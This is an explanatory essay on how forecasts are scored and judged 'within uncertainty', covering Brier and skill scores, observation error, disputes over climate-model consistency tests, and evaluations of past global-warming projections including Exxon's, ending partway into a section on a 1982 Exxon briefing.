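The table follows from the formula for the expected Brier score, q(1 − q) + (p − q)², where q is the true chance of the event and p is the forecast probability. The second term is zero when p equals q, but the first is above zero unless the event is certain to happen or certain not to. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) uses this algebra to prove that even the true probabilities have an expected Brier score above zero when outcomes are uncertain.

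A forecaster can score one only by always claiming certainty, which in this example lowers the expected skill from 0.36 to 0.20. Over ten days, a forecaster who does this has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of being right every time and scoring exactly one by luck. Their expected skill over the next ten days would still be only 0.20.

Another way to see the ceiling is to split the score into parts, as *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) does:

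Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability term

Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens, so the forecaster cannot change it. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate days with different chances of rain, and the reliability term is a penalty for stating the wrong probabilities. The ideal forecaster scores 0.25 − 0.09 + 0 = 0.16. The forecaster who always claims certainty separates the days equally well but has a reliability penalty of 0.04. A perfect score would need a resolution of 0.25, so the forecaster would have to know each day whether it will rain.

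The highest skill a forecast can reach depends on the information available. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) points out that forecasts do not reach the upper bound of one, and gives a tighter bound, which is the skill of the best forecast possible with the same information. Better information raises this bound. Suppose a new radar can split the days with a 0.8 chance equally into days with a 0.95 chance and days with a 0.65 chance, and the other days into 0.35 and 0.05. The ideal forecaster's skill then rises from 0.36 to 0.45.

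Forecasts of a single number have a ceiling for the same reason. Wheatcroft's example is the Old Faithful geyser in Yellowstone, where the wait between eruptions tends to be either short or long. Suppose the wait is 50 minutes half the time and 90 minutes the other half, in no predictable order. Guessing 50 or 90 at random gives an RMSE of about 28 minutes. Forecasting 70 every time gives an RMSE of 20 minutes, the lowest possible, even though the wait is never 70 minutes.

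A forecast's score can therefore move closer to one without the forecast containing any more information. Bonavita and Geer (2026), in *Separating the signal from the noise*, make this point about weather forecasts. Forecasting centres run a model many times from slightly different starting states, and the average of these runs usually has a lower RMSE than a typical run. Averaging smooths out the unpredictable details, but it does not make the forecast better at distinguishing between outcomes.

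Projections of global warming have a similar limit. A projection could get the warming caused by greenhouse gases exactly right and still miss the natural ups and downs of individual years. Part of the 18% gap between Exxon's projection and a perfect score may therefore be error that no projection could have removed.

### Wheatcroft's objection

Wheatcroft argues that skill scores for probability forecasts measure progress towards a forecaster who knows the outcome, which is impossible. The ideal rain forecaster has a skill score of only 0.36, which suggests a lot of room for improvement even though its forecasts cannot be improved.

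A fairer formula would replace the perfect forecast with the ideal one:

SS_prob = (A_forecast − A_reference) / (A_ideal − A_reference)

On this scale the ideal rain forecaster scores one and the cautious forecaster scores 0.08/0.09 = 0.89. But calculating these scores requires the true probabilities, which are known in an invented example but never in practice. Wheatcroft therefore recommends the plain difference between the two scores, A_forecast − A_reference, called "relative skill". For the ideal forecaster it is 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09, and a negative value means less error than the reference. The plain difference also avoids a bias that division causes in small samples.

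The argument is strongest for the ignorance score, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The difference between two ignorance scores is the number of bits of information gained. The ideal rain forecaster averages 0.72 bits and climatology averages 1 bit, so the gain is 0.28 bits. Since 2^0.28 is about 1.21, the ideal forecaster typically gave the outcome about 21% more probability than climatology did. The skill score is also 0.28 here, but only because climatology scores exactly 1 bit. In general, the skill score alone is not enough to work out the gain in probability.

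For a continuous quantity such as temperature, the ignorance score cannot be converted into a usable skill score. The forecaster states a probability density, which has no upper limit, so the perfect score is infinite, and the skill formula needs a finite perfect score to define a skill of one.

The plain difference also has a serious weakness, because it depends on how variable the weather is. Take an event that happens on 2% of days. Climatology scores 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, so no forecast can improve on it by more than 0.0196. A forecast that removes half of this error has a relative skill of −0.0098. The ideal rain forecaster's −0.09 looks about nine times better, but its skill score is lower, at 0.36 compared with 0.50. Differences between forecasts of temperature and rainfall are even harder to compare because they are in different units, whereas skill scores put all of these on one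 scale.

The highest attainable score differs from case to case, so that scale is less uniform than it looks. A skill of 0.36 is the best possible for the rain in the example but might be poor for something more predictable. Wheatcroft is right that the distance to one does not measure possible improvement. This changes how to read the score but does not justify dropping it. If a verifier publishes the forecast's error and the reference's error beside the skill score, readers can also work out the difference between the two errors.

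### Probability forecasts and imperfect observations

Errors in the observations of an uncertain event lower the ceiling further. Suppose the rain records in the example are wrong on 10% of days, whether it rained or not. On days with a true chance of 0.8, the records show rain 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. The ideal forecaster's expected Brier score rises from 0.16 to 0.196, and the skill falls from 0.36 to 0.22.

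The ranking of forecasters can also change. A forecaster who states 0.74 and 0.26 has an expected score of 0.192, which beats the ideal forecaster's 0.196. *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* (Ferro, 2017) identified this problem: ordinary scores favour good forecasts of the observations over good forecasts of the truth. They can also hide real changes in forecast quality if the quality of the observations changes over time.

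Ferro's solution is a score that equals, on average, the one that the forecast would have received against the truth. For the Brier score it needs two error rates: r₀, the chance that the data show an event that did not happen, and r₁, the chance that they miss one that did. The corrected score for a single forecast is

(p − y)² + r × (2p − 1)(1 − 2y) / (1 − r₀ − r₁)

where r is r₁ if the data show the event and r₀ if they do not. In the example both rates are 0.1. A forecast of 0.8 then scores −0.035 if the records show rain and 0.715 if they do not, in place of 0.04 and 0.64. When it truly rained, the records are right nine times in ten, so the average is 0.9 × (−0.035) + 0.1 × 0.715 = 0.04, exactly the score for a correct record. The ideal forecaster gets back to 0.16 and beats the one who says 0.74 and 0.26, who now scores 0.164. A single corrected score can be negative, so only averages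 are worth reading.

Ferro also corrected a score for forecasts that state a mean and a spread. Bessac and Naveau (2021) write out the correction in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*. It subtracts the variance of the observational error from the squared error, as Hargreaves and colleagues do.

Wessel and colleagues applied a correction of this kind in 2026 to a dispute about AI weather models. They compared two AI models, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, with the European centre's physics-based forecasts of record heat. Each system issued many forecasts at once, and their spread gives the probability of a record. For forecasts three days ahead, the AI models' Brier scores were 24% and 21% lower than the physics-based model's when HRES-fc0 was used as the truth, but the physics-based model did better when ERA5 was used.

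Most of the AI models' losses when scored against ERA5 came from records that appear only in HRES-fc0, which these models had been trained to reproduce. By contrast, in 2020 an AI model trained only on ERA5 clearly beat the physics-based model when scored against ERA5 but was the worst of all the models when scored against HRES-fc0.

The correction treated one dataset as the truth and the other as an imperfect observation of it, then swapped their roles. Wessel and colleagues let the error rates vary with the forecast probability. They took this method from *Uncertainties in the observational reference* (Ramon, Lledó and colleagues, 2023), which studied how an arbitrary choice of data distorts the measured skill of seasonal forecasts. With the correction, the AI models performed better whichever dataset served as the truth.

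This result needs some caution because the correction becomes unreliable when r₀ + r₁ is close to 1. The data then contain almost no information about the truth, and the formula divides by nearly zero. Wessel and colleagues treat the score only as a diagnostic when 1 − r₀ − r₁ is below 0.05, which happened at the most extreme thresholds. Another reason for caution is that the error rates came from the disagreement between two datasets, neither of which is the truth.

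A comparison with 5,778 weather stations is more convincing, since neither AI model had trained directly on the station readings. Three days ahead, the Brier scores of WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen for record heat were 10% and 7% lower than the physics-based model's. These improvements were less than half as large as those measured against HRES-fc0.

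## What it means to be within uncertainty

Besides scoring a forecast against a reference, a verifier can ask whether its error is larger than the known uncertainties can explain. If it is not, people often say that the forecast and the observation agree "within uncertainty", but they use this phrase for three different tests:

- The forecast lies inside the observation's uncertainty band.
- The observation lies inside the forecast's uncertainty band.
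- The 95% confidence interval of the difference between them includes zero.

An uncertainty band is a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability, here 95%. The table applies the tests to four forecasts of 12°C, assuming that forecast and observation errors are independent.

| Forecast (°C) | Observation (°C) | Forecast in observation's band? | Observation in forecast's band? | Interval of difference includes zero? |
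|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 ± 2 | 10.5 ± 0.1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 12 ± 0.5 | 10.5 ± 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 12 ± 1 | 10.8 ± 1 | No | No | Yes |
| 12 ± 1 | 10.3 ± 1 | No | No | No |

The difference test is the most lenient because it allows for both uncertainties. If the errors are independent, a forecast that passes either of the other tests also passes this one.

### Pielke, Annan and the observation's band

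In January 2006 the climatologist Roger Pielke Sr. argued that it was misleading to give policymakers climate projections for decades ahead. He wrote in *What is the Meaning of a "Multi-Decadal Climate Projection"?* that global models "have not demonstrated skill at accurately predicting historic changes in the global climate" (Pielke, 2006). He wanted readers to treat projections as sensitivity studies, which test how a model responds to different inputs, and wanted scientists to stop attaching dates such as 2050 to them.

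The climate scientist James Annan disputed this, and the argument soon turned to the meaning of "skill". Climate Audit's *Bürger and "Skill"* (2007) quotes the main exchanges. Pielke regarded skill as "an absolute measure of forecast error with respect to observed data". Annan took this to mean that a model has no skill if it misses the observed trend or variability by more than the uncertainty of the data. He objected that forecasters use the word to mean a comparison with a reference forecast, and challenged Pielke to find one peer-reviewed paper that used the data themselves as the reference.

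Annan was right about the word "skill", but Pielke's concern was reasonable. A model can beat a forecast of no change and still be too inaccurate for planning a reservoir. Annan also had a short derivation to show that the uncertainty of the data is the wrong standard for how accurate a model has to be.

Let t be the true value, o the observation and m the model's value, and let d be the model's true error, so that m = t + d. The difference between model and observation is then

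m − o = (t − o) + d

Squaring both sides and averaging over many cases, which E stands for, gives

E[(m − o)²] = E[(t − o)²] + 2E[(t − o)d] + E[d²]

The middle term is zero if the observational errors average zero and are unrelated to the model's errors. This leaves the same sum that lowered a perfect forecast's score in the previous section:

E[(m − o)²] = E[(t − o)²] + E[d²]

The first term on the right is the mean squared observational error. The second term cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the model is perfect. Any imperfect model must therefore differ from the data, on average, by more than the data differ from the truth. Annan concluded that Pielke's standard would reject every model of any real system, however useful.

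Suppose a weather forecast has a true RMSE of 1°C and the thermometer has an RMS error of 0.1°C. The forecast will differ from the readings by √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005°C, which is about ten times the thermometer's error. With a thermometer ten times as precise, the ratio would be about a hundred, although the forecast would be no better.

Annan's conclusion is slightly too strong. The derivation is about averages, and a 95% band extends about twice the RMS error on each side of the observation, so a nearly perfect model can fall inside it. If the thermometer's errors are normally distributed, a forecast that is wrong by 0.05°C will lie inside the band more than 90% of the time, one that is wrong by 0.3°C only about 15% of the time, and one that is wrong by 1°C almost never. Since weather and climate model errors are usually much larger than instrument errors, Annan's argument holds in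 most practical cases.

Annan proposed checking instead whether the observation lies inside the forecast's band. If the forecast is 12 ± 2°C and the thermometer reads 10.5°C, the forecast passes whether the thermometer is accurate to 0.5°C or 0.1°C. It also passes the difference test, because the gap of 1.5°C is smaller than the half-width of the interval, which is 2.06°C with the less accurate thermometer and 2.00°C with the more accurate one.

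Checking whether a reading falls within the forecast's band works less well when the observational error is large, as Annan acknowledged. A reading of 10 ± 2°C does not refute a forecast of 12 ± 1°C, because the true temperature could easily have been above 11°C. The reading is outside the forecast's band, but the difference test sensibly counts it as consistent with the forecast, because the 2°C gap is less than the half-width of √(1² + 2²) = 2.24°C.

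Annan's test also requires the forecaster to state a range, and it rewards vagueness. A forecast of 12 ± 20°C would almost never fail.

The meteorologist Henk Tennekes told both men that skill is ultimately "a judgment, not a calculation". He was right about the choice of test and the accuracy a user needs, but once people agree on these, the rest is arithmetic. In *Do models accurately predict climate change?*, Pielke (2015) still complained that climate scientists relied on comparing model runs with and without greenhouse gases instead of testing the models' skill at reproducing observed changes over several decades.

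### The difference test

Hausfather and colleagues use the difference test for past projections of global warming. They call a projection that passes it consistent with observations. When the errors are independent and roughly normal, the half-width of that interval is

U_difference = √(U_forecast² + U_observation²)

where each U is the half-width of a 95% band. The projection is consistent if the gap between forecast and observation is no larger than U_difference.

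People often take a shortcut and check whether the two error bars on a graph overlap. This can give the wrong answer. Suppose that a model projects warming of 0.24 ± 0.04°C per decade and the observed trend is 0.17 ± 0.04°C per decade. The model's bar runs from 0.20 to 0.28 and the observed one from 0.13 to 0.21, so they overlap. But the gap is 0.07, and the half-width of the difference is

√(0.04² + 0.04²) = 0.057

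The interval for the difference therefore runs from about 0.013 to 0.127. It excludes zero, so the projection is inconsistent with the observation.

Bars of equal length overlap until the gap between the estimates is twice the bars' half-width. The difference test allows a gap of only about 1.4 times the half-width, because two independent estimates are unlikely to be wrong by their full margins in opposite directions. Checking for overlap misses many real disagreements, because the bars of two estimates of the same true value would fail to overlap only about 0.6% of the time. Requiring each estimate to lie inside the other's bar is too strict and would reject about 17% of pairs that share a true value.

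These figures depend on the errors being independent. If they have a correlation r, the formula becomes

U_difference = √(U_forecast² + U_observation² − 2r × U_forecast × U_observation)

A positive correlation narrows the interval, which makes the test stricter. In the example, the projection would pass the test only if the correlation were below about −0.53.

Deciding what the uncertainties should include is harder than the arithmetic. For a temperature trend, the largest source of uncertainty is often natural variability. Santer, Thorne and colleagues (2008), in *Consistency of modelled and observed temperature trends in the tropical troposphere*, show this with five runs of one Japanese climate model. The runs had the same physics and forcing (the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by drivers such as carbon dioxide) and differed only in their starting state. Yet the warming of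 the tropical lower atmosphere from 1979 to 1999 ranged from 0.04 to 0.37°C per decade. Much of the difference came from the timing of El Niño. The real world has had only one run, so its trend also includes an unknown contribution from natural variability.

Analysts usually estimate this amount from the scatter of the data around a straight line. The complication is that warm months tend to follow warm months, so each month adds little new information. Santer and colleagues allow for this by replacing the number of months, n, with an effective number:

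n_effective = n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between one month's departure from the trend line and the next month's. In one satellite record, ρ is 0.884, so 252 months of data are equivalent to only about 16 independent months. The standard error of the trend is therefore more than four times as large as it would be if the months were independent.

Measurement error adds to this. Satellites drift in their orbits, new instruments replace old ones, and research groups correct for these changes in different ways. For the tropical lower atmosphere, Remote Sensing Systems (RSS) found a trend of 0.166°C per decade, while the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH) found 0.060°C per decade, largely from the same instruments.

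The forecast has its own uncertainty, which can come from natural variability within the model, differences between models and errors in the assumed forcing. Natural variability is easy to count twice, once as scatter in the observations and again as the spread of a model's runs. Leaving it out is a worse mistake, and doing so started one well-known dispute.

### Tropical temperatures: Douglass against Santer

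Climate models predict that greenhouse gases will warm the tropical atmosphere faster than the surface below it. Early satellite and balloon records showed little sign of this. In 2007 David Douglass, John Christy, Benjamin Pearson and Fred Singer compared the records with a large set of model runs and concluded that the two disagreed by a statistically significant amount. Singer went further and wrote that their evidence "clearly falsifies the hypothesis of anthropogenic greenhouse warming".

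Santer and colleagues repeated the comparison with 49 runs from 19 models. These are the trends for the tropical lower atmosphere from 1979 to 1999:

| | Trend (°C per decade) | Measure of uncertainty (°C per decade) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the models | 0.215 | Standard deviation between models: 0.092 |
| RSS satellite record | 0.166 | Standard error of the trend: 0.132 |
| UAH satellite record | 0.060 | Standard error of the trend: 0.138 |

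Douglass and colleagues compared the gap between the average model trend and the observed trend with the standard error of the model average. This standard error is the standard deviation of the model trends divided by roughly the square root of the number of models, or about 0.02°C per decade. By this measure, the RSS trend is 2.25 standard errors below the model average and the UAH trend is 7.16 below. A gap of more than about 2 standard errors counts as significant, so both records appear to contradict the models.

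The test is mistaken because the standard error of an average describes how precisely we know the average, not how far a single outcome may be from it. Suppose we measure 10,000 men whose heights have a standard deviation of 7 cm. The standard error of their average height is only 0.07 cm, so a man 3 cm taller than average is more than 40 standard errors away from it, though his height is not unusual. In the same way, adding more models would shrink the standard error until the real climate was bound to fail the test, even if every model were perfect.

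Santer and colleagues used artificial data to check the test applied by Douglass and colleagues. They generated 19 random temperature series from the same statistical process, treated each in turn as the "observations" and compared it with the average of the rest. A sound test at the 5% level should find a significant difference about 5% of the time. This test found one 65% of the time with 19 series and 84% of the time with 100.

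The test improved greatly once Santer and colleagues added the uncertainty of the observed trend:

d = (model average − observed trend) / √(standard error of model average² + standard error of observed trend²)

The RSS trend was then 0.37 standard errors from the model average, and the UAH trend 1.11. On the artificial data, the corrected test's error rate was within one or two percentage points of the intended rate. The formula still contains the standard error of the model average, which is legitimate here because the test compares the models' average response with the forced part of the observed trend, and the second term allows for natural variability in the observations.

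Santer and colleagues also compared each model run with each satellite record separately. At the 5% level, none of the 49 runs had a trend significantly different from the RSS trend, and only one had a trend significantly different from the UAH trend.

The choice of data also mattered. Douglass and colleagues had access to three versions of one balloon record but presented only the one with little warming in the tropical atmosphere. The two later versions had pronounced warming there.

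The experiment with artificial data seems to settle the statistical point. A test that usually finds a difference between series from the same source cannot show that the models are wrong. The models could still be wrong, and critics of Santer and colleagues complained that the models agreed with the observations only because their spread was so wide.

### Scafetta against Schmidt, Jones and Kennedy

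A similar argument broke out in 2022 over the equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) of the models in CMIP6, a large archive of climate model runs. ECS is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Scafetta (2022), in *Advanced Testing of Low, Medium, and High ECS CMIP6 GCM Simulations*, compared the models with the ERA5 temperature record and concluded that every model with an ECS above 3°C had overestimated recent warming, and that even the models with low ECS failed a statistical test over 60% of the Earth's surface.

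Within days, Schmidt, Jones and Kennedy objected in *Issues and Errors in "Advanced Testing of Low, Medium, and High ECS…"* that Scafetta had given no uncertainty for the observed warming and had used the average of each model's runs. They put the warming between 1980–1990 and 2011–2021 at 0.58 ± 0.10°C, where the margin reflects natural variability. Of 172 individual runs, 49 fell inside that range. These came from 18 models, nine of which had an ECS above 3°C. They also found that Scafetta's test of the Earth's surface, like the test in the Douglass paper, would reject even a perfect model if it had enough runs.

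The averages hid a lot of variation between runs of the same model. In RealClimate's *The Scafetta Saga* (2023), Schmidt lists three runs of a Norwegian model that warmed by 0.77, 0.63 and 0.44°C. The first is above the observed range, the second is inside it and the third is below it.

Schmidt and colleagues suggested comparing the gap between modelled and observed warming with the spread of the model's runs combined with the standard error of the observed warming. This formula is probably too lenient, since both quantities mainly measure natural variability. The choice of formula can decide whether a model falls within the uncertainty. For example, six runs of the American model CESM2 warmed by 0.75°C on average, about 0.17°C more than ERA5.

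| Uncertainty used for CESM2 | Size (°C) | Gap divided by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the model's average only | 0.032 | 5.4 |
| The same, combined with the standard error of the observed warming | 0.060 | 2.9 |
| Spread of the runs, combined with the standard error of the observed warming | 0.093 | 1.9 |

With a threshold of about 2, the model passes only under the formula that Schmidt and colleagues suggested. In the middle row, which counts natural variability in the observations once, the model still appears to warm too much. Its response to greenhouse gases may not be the cause. Schmidt and colleagues cite research that traced up to 0.2°C of spurious warming in CESM2 to its data on smoke from fires.

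Counting a model as compatible when any of its runs falls inside the observed range is also generous, because a model with 25 runs has many more chances to land there than a model with one. Schmidt and colleagues did not claim all the models were equally good, and noted that several other studies had found poor results for models with an ECS above about 4.5°C.

The journal published their criticism as a formal comment in September 2023, together with Scafetta's reply. In *Reply to "Comment on 'Advanced Testing of Low, Medium, and High ECS…'"*, Scafetta (2023) argued that the 0.10°C margin was five to ten times too large and contradicted published estimates of ERA5's accuracy. He accused the critics of confusing natural variability with random noise. He also maintained that a later paper of his had confirmed the original conclusions, although RealClimate (2022) had already objected that its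 graphs still showed observations compatible with many models with medium and even high ECS.

Scafetta and Schmidt roughly agree on the size of the measurement error. A margin five to ten times smaller would be 0.01 to 0.02°C, and Schmidt's own estimate is about 0.016°C. Schmidt replied that the argument would be the same even if ERA5 were perfect. Scafetta's narrow margin is the uncertainty in how much the Earth actually warmed. To judge whether a model responds correctly to greenhouse gases, one must also allow for the somewhat warmer or cooler decade that the same forcing could have produced. Without that allowance, the model has to reproduce the particular natural ups and downs that happened to occur, which is also the problem with Pielke's standard.

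### Why passing can be weak evidence

A wide uncertainty band helps prevent a good model from being rejected unfairly, but it also makes a bad model harder to reject. In *The Consistent-With Chronicles* (2008), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. asked what observations would be inconsistent with climate models. A few readers suggested a change of 10°C in a decade or glaciers over New York City. Pielke concluded that if every plausible observation is consistent with the models, then "you are saying absolutely nothing" when you call one consistent.

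The tropical temperature trends have this problem. With a margin of two standard errors, the RSS trend was between −0.10 and 0.43°C per decade and the UAH trend between −0.22 and 0.34. Both ranges include the model average of 0.215, but they also include zero, so a forecast of no change would have passed the same test.

A pass is stronger evidence for a forecast when a wrong forecast is less likely to pass. Suppose the true trend is 0.2°C per decade, and one model predicts exactly this while another predicts no warming. If the standard error of the difference is 0.15, the correct model passes 95% of the time and the wrong one 73% of the time. The correct model is then only 1.3 times as likely to pass, so a pass is hardly any evidence for it. If the standard error is 0.05, the wrong model passes only 2% of the time, and the correct one is about 46 times as likely to pass.

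Short periods have wider bands because natural variability has less time to average out. RealClimate (2008) calculated that eight years of cooling would be consistent with the models of the time, but twenty years would be very nearly inconsistent with them. Hausfather and colleagues left the projection from the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change out of their main analysis because they had only ten years of observations to compare it with, and the uncertainties were too large for a useful conclusion.

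A model can also pass because its variability is too large. Across models in the CMIP6 archive, the 95% spread of a model's runs ranged from 0.05 to 0.42°C. If a verifier uses each model's spread as the uncertainty, a model with unrealistically large swings can pass much more easily than a steady one.

A longer record reduces the uncertainty, and so does choosing a quantity in which the natural variability cancels. El Niño warms the tropical surface and the air above it together, so the difference between their temperatures is much steadier than either temperature alone. The standard error is 0.138°C per decade for the UAH trend and 0.117 for the trend in one surface record. The difference between the trends has a standard error of only 0.036, compared with 0.18 if their errors were independent, so it provides a much stricter test.

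Santer and colleagues ran this stricter test on the same 49 runs. When the test used the UAH trend alone, 48 runs had passed, but between 15 and 43 failed the stricter test with UAH at the 5% level, depending on the surface record. With the RSS record, no more than one run failed, whichever surface record they used. The agreement with RSS is therefore much better evidence for the models than the earlier passes were, provided that RSS corrected the satellite data more accurately than UAH.

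## Why a projection can score high and still fail the uncertainty test

A skill score and a consistency test both use the gap between the forecast and the observation. The skill score compares that gap with the error of the reference forecast, while the consistency test compares it with the uncertainty. A projection can therefore score high and still fail the consistency test if the gap is small compared with the reference forecast's error but large compared with the uncertainty.

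### The pass mark

Projections of global warming make this easy to work out, because a verifier can reduce each of them to a single trend in °C per decade. Let m be the forecast trend and o the observed one. With only one pair of trends, the RMSE is just the size of the gap, |m − o|. A forecast of no change has a trend of zero, so its error is |o|, and the skill score is

S = 1 − |m − o| / |o|

Now let h be the half-width of the 95% confidence interval of the difference. The projection is consistent with observations if |m − o| is no larger than h. Dividing both sides by |o| and subtracting them from one turns this into a condition on the skill score:

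S ≥ 1 − h / |o|

A projection passes the consistency test if its skill score is at least as large as the right-hand side. This threshold depends on how large the uncertainty is compared with the warming that occurred, so it differs from one projection to the next.

Suppose that the observed trend is 0.18°C per decade, and compare two projections:

| | Projection A | Projection B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast trend (°C per decade) | 0.21 | 0.25 |
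| Gap from the observed trend | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Half-width h | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| Skill score | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Pass mark | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Consistent with observations? | No | Yes |

Projection B's error is more than twice as large as A's, yet B passes the uncertainty test and A fails. A removed five-sixths of the error of a no-change forecast, which gives it a high score, but the remaining sixth is slightly more than the uncertainties can explain.

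Published scores follow this formula closely. Hausfather and colleagues report that the middle scenario of Hansen's 1988 forecast overestimated the warming that followed by about 54%. The formula gives a skill of 1 − 0.54 = 0.46, and their published score is 0.48. A small difference is expected because the published score is a median that allows for differences between temperature records.

Scoring trends rather than individual years also explains how some projections can score as high as 99%, because fitting a trend averages out most of the yearly scatter. If yearly temperatures scatter by about 0.1°C around a steady rise of 0.18°C per decade, a projection with exactly the right trend would score only about 70% over 35 years if it were scored year by year.

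The consistency test does not use the reference forecast, so changing the reference does not change which projections pass. Suppose the reference is a continued trend of 0.15°C per decade, which misses the observed trend by only 0.03. Projection A's skill falls from 0.83 to 0, and its pass mark falls from 0.86 to 0.17, so it still fails. Projection B's skill falls to −1.33 and its pass mark to −2, so it still passes, although its error is now much larger than the reference's.

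### What moves the pass mark

The longer the record, the higher a projection must score to fall within the uncertainty. If the scatter around the trend line stays the same, the uncertainty of a fitted trend is roughly proportional to the record length to the power of −1.5, so doubling the record cuts the uncertainty to about 35%. The next table is based on a half-width of 0.09 after 15 years and on the assumptions that the observed trend stays at 0.18 and that all the uncertainty comes from the observations.

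| Length of record (years) | Half-width h | Pass mark | Projection A (skill 0.83) | Projection B (skill 0.61) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.090 | 0.50 | Pass | Pass |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.68 | Pass | Fail |
| 30 | 0.032 | 0.82 | Pass | Fail |
| 40 | 0.021 | 0.89 | Fail | Fail |

The skill scores are the same in every row and neither projection became less accurate, but the longer record makes smaller errors detectable. With enough data, any projection with a real error and no uncertainty band of its own will fail. A projection can therefore score high and still fail only when the observations are fairly precise.

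A wider forecast band makes the test easier to pass. If the observed trend has a margin of ±0.025 and Projection A has no band, h is 0.025 and A fails. If the forecaster had stated a band of ±0.02, h would be √(0.025² + 0.02²) = 0.032, the pass mark would fall to 0.82, and A would pass. Its skill score would still be 0.83, because the score uses only the central forecast.

The forecast band also limits how high the pass mark can go, because h cannot be smaller than the band's half-width, however long the record. For a projection with a band of ±0.05, the pass mark is at most 1 − 0.05/0.18 = 0.72, so any higher score passes. If h is larger than the observed trend, the pass mark is negative and even a projection with no skill can pass.

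### Seventeen projections from 1970 to 2001

Hausfather and colleagues tested how well past climate models had predicted later warming. They searched for papers from before the early 1990s that gave both a series of future temperatures and the forcing behind it, and found 11 papers with 14 projections. They added the projections in the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), making 17 in all. They compared each projection with five temperature records, from its publication until the end of 2017 or until the projection ended. The modellers could not have tuned their models to these data, which did not yet exist.

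The average skill score was 0.69. (This figure seems to include the IPCC's 2007 projection, which they left out of the main analysis; the other 17 scores average 0.70.) Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observations:

| Projection | Period | Skill | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen 1981, scenario 1 | 1981–2017 | 0.93 | Consistent |
| Mitchell 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.91 | Consistent |
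| Broecker 1975 | 1975–2010 | 0.85 | Consistent |
| Manabe 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.84 | Consistent |
| Sawyer 1972 | 1972–2000 | 0.83 | Consistent |
| IPCC, third report | 2001–2017 | 0.81 | Consistent |
| Benson 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.78 | Consistent |
| Hansen 1981, scenario 2a | 1981–2017 | 0.77 | Too cool |
| Schneider and Thompson 1981 | 1981–2017 | 0.76 | Too warm |
| IPCC, second report | 1995–2017 | 0.73 | Consistent |
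| Manabe and Stouffer 1993 | 1993–2017 | 0.71 | Consistent |
| Nordhaus 1977 | 1977–2017 | 0.67 | Too warm |
| Hansen 1988, scenario C | 1988–2017 | 0.66 | Too cool |
| IPCC, first report | 1990–2017 | 0.63 | Consistent |
| Hansen 1988, scenario B | 1988–2017 | 0.48 | Too warm |
| Hansen 1988, scenario A | 1988–2017 | 0.38 | Too warm |
| Rasool and Schneider 1971 | 1971–2000 | 0.19 | Too cool |

Skill and consistency go together to some extent. The consistent projections have an average skill of 0.80 and the others 0.56, and every projection above 0.77 passed. But the results are mixed in the middle of the table. Scenario 2a of Hansen's 1981 paper (0.77) and the projection by Schneider and Thompson (0.76) both failed, while the IPCC's 1990 projection passed with 0.63. Even the best single cut-off on the skill score would misclassify three of the 17 projections.

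The length of the record probably explains much of this. The three projections that passed with scores below 0.77 cover 23, 25 and 28 years. The four that failed with scores between 0.66 and 0.77 cover 30 to 41 years.

Record length may not fully explain the result for the IPCC's 1990 projection. Scenario 2a failed with a score of 0.77, so its pass mark was above 0.77 and h was less than 23% of the observed trend. By the rule above, shortening the record from 37 to 28 years makes h about 1.5 times as large, so h would be at most 35% of the trend and the pass mark at least 0.65. The IPCC projection scored 0.63. More scatter in the later data or a wider forecast band could explain the remaining difference. This calculation is rough because the scores are medians over several records.

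All three scenarios of Hansen's 1988 forecast had positive skill but failed the uncertainty test. Defenders of the forecast can therefore be right that it had skill, and critics can be right that it was inconsistent with observations. Some projections failed because of wrong assumptions about forcing. When Hausfather and colleagues account for this, 14 of the 17 projections pass.

The comparison is also slightly biased against the models. A model's global temperature is the air temperature near the surface, but the observational records combine air temperatures over land with water temperatures at sea, and the water has warmed more slowly than the air above it. Hausfather and colleagues put the difference at about 7% of the trend. A perfect model would therefore appear to warm about 7 to 8% too fast and score about 0.92, while a model that warmed slightly too little could score 1. For a trend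 of 0.18°C per decade, the difference is only about 0.013°C per decade, but that could change the result in a close case.

### ExxonMobil's sixteen projections

Supran and colleagues applied the same methods to projections by Exxon and by ExxonMobil, the company formed when Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999. They reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers, and found 16 temperature projections in 12 of them, dating from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists produced 12 of the projections with models they built or ran themselves, usually with academic co-authors. The other four came from outside research that company scientists had reported.

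The researchers digitised the old graphs, fitted a straight line to each projection and compared it with the observed trend from the year of publication to 2019, or to the projection's last year if that was earlier. If a graph showed separate lines for high, middle and low emissions, they counted each line as a projection. If it showed error bars around a line, for example because the response to carbon dioxide was uncertain, they included the bars in that projection's uncertainty.

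The average skill score was 67%, and the average for the company's own models was 72%. Ten of the 16 projections were consistent with observations, two were too warm, and four were too cool. The best score was 99%, for the middle scenario of a 1985 paper by Martin Hoffert and Brian Flannery.

The worst score was −22%, for a projection that an Exxon scientist showed to management in 1977. Some text copies of the paper drop the minus sign, but the interval beside the score, from −55 to −4, shows that it is negative. So does the average, which would be 70% instead of 67% if the score were +22%. A score of −22% means that the error was 1.22 times the observed trend. The projection overestimated the warming, so its trend was about 2.2 times the observed trend.

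### The 1982 projection

The projection that scored 82% comes from a briefing on the greenhouse effect that M. B. Glaser, an environmental affairs manager at Exxon Research and Engineering, sent to Exxon's management in November 1982. Glaser's covering letter asked recipients not to distribute the briefing outside the company. Justin Anderson, a lawyer for ExxonMobil, attached a copy to a 2020 court filing, *Affidavit of Justin Anderson*.

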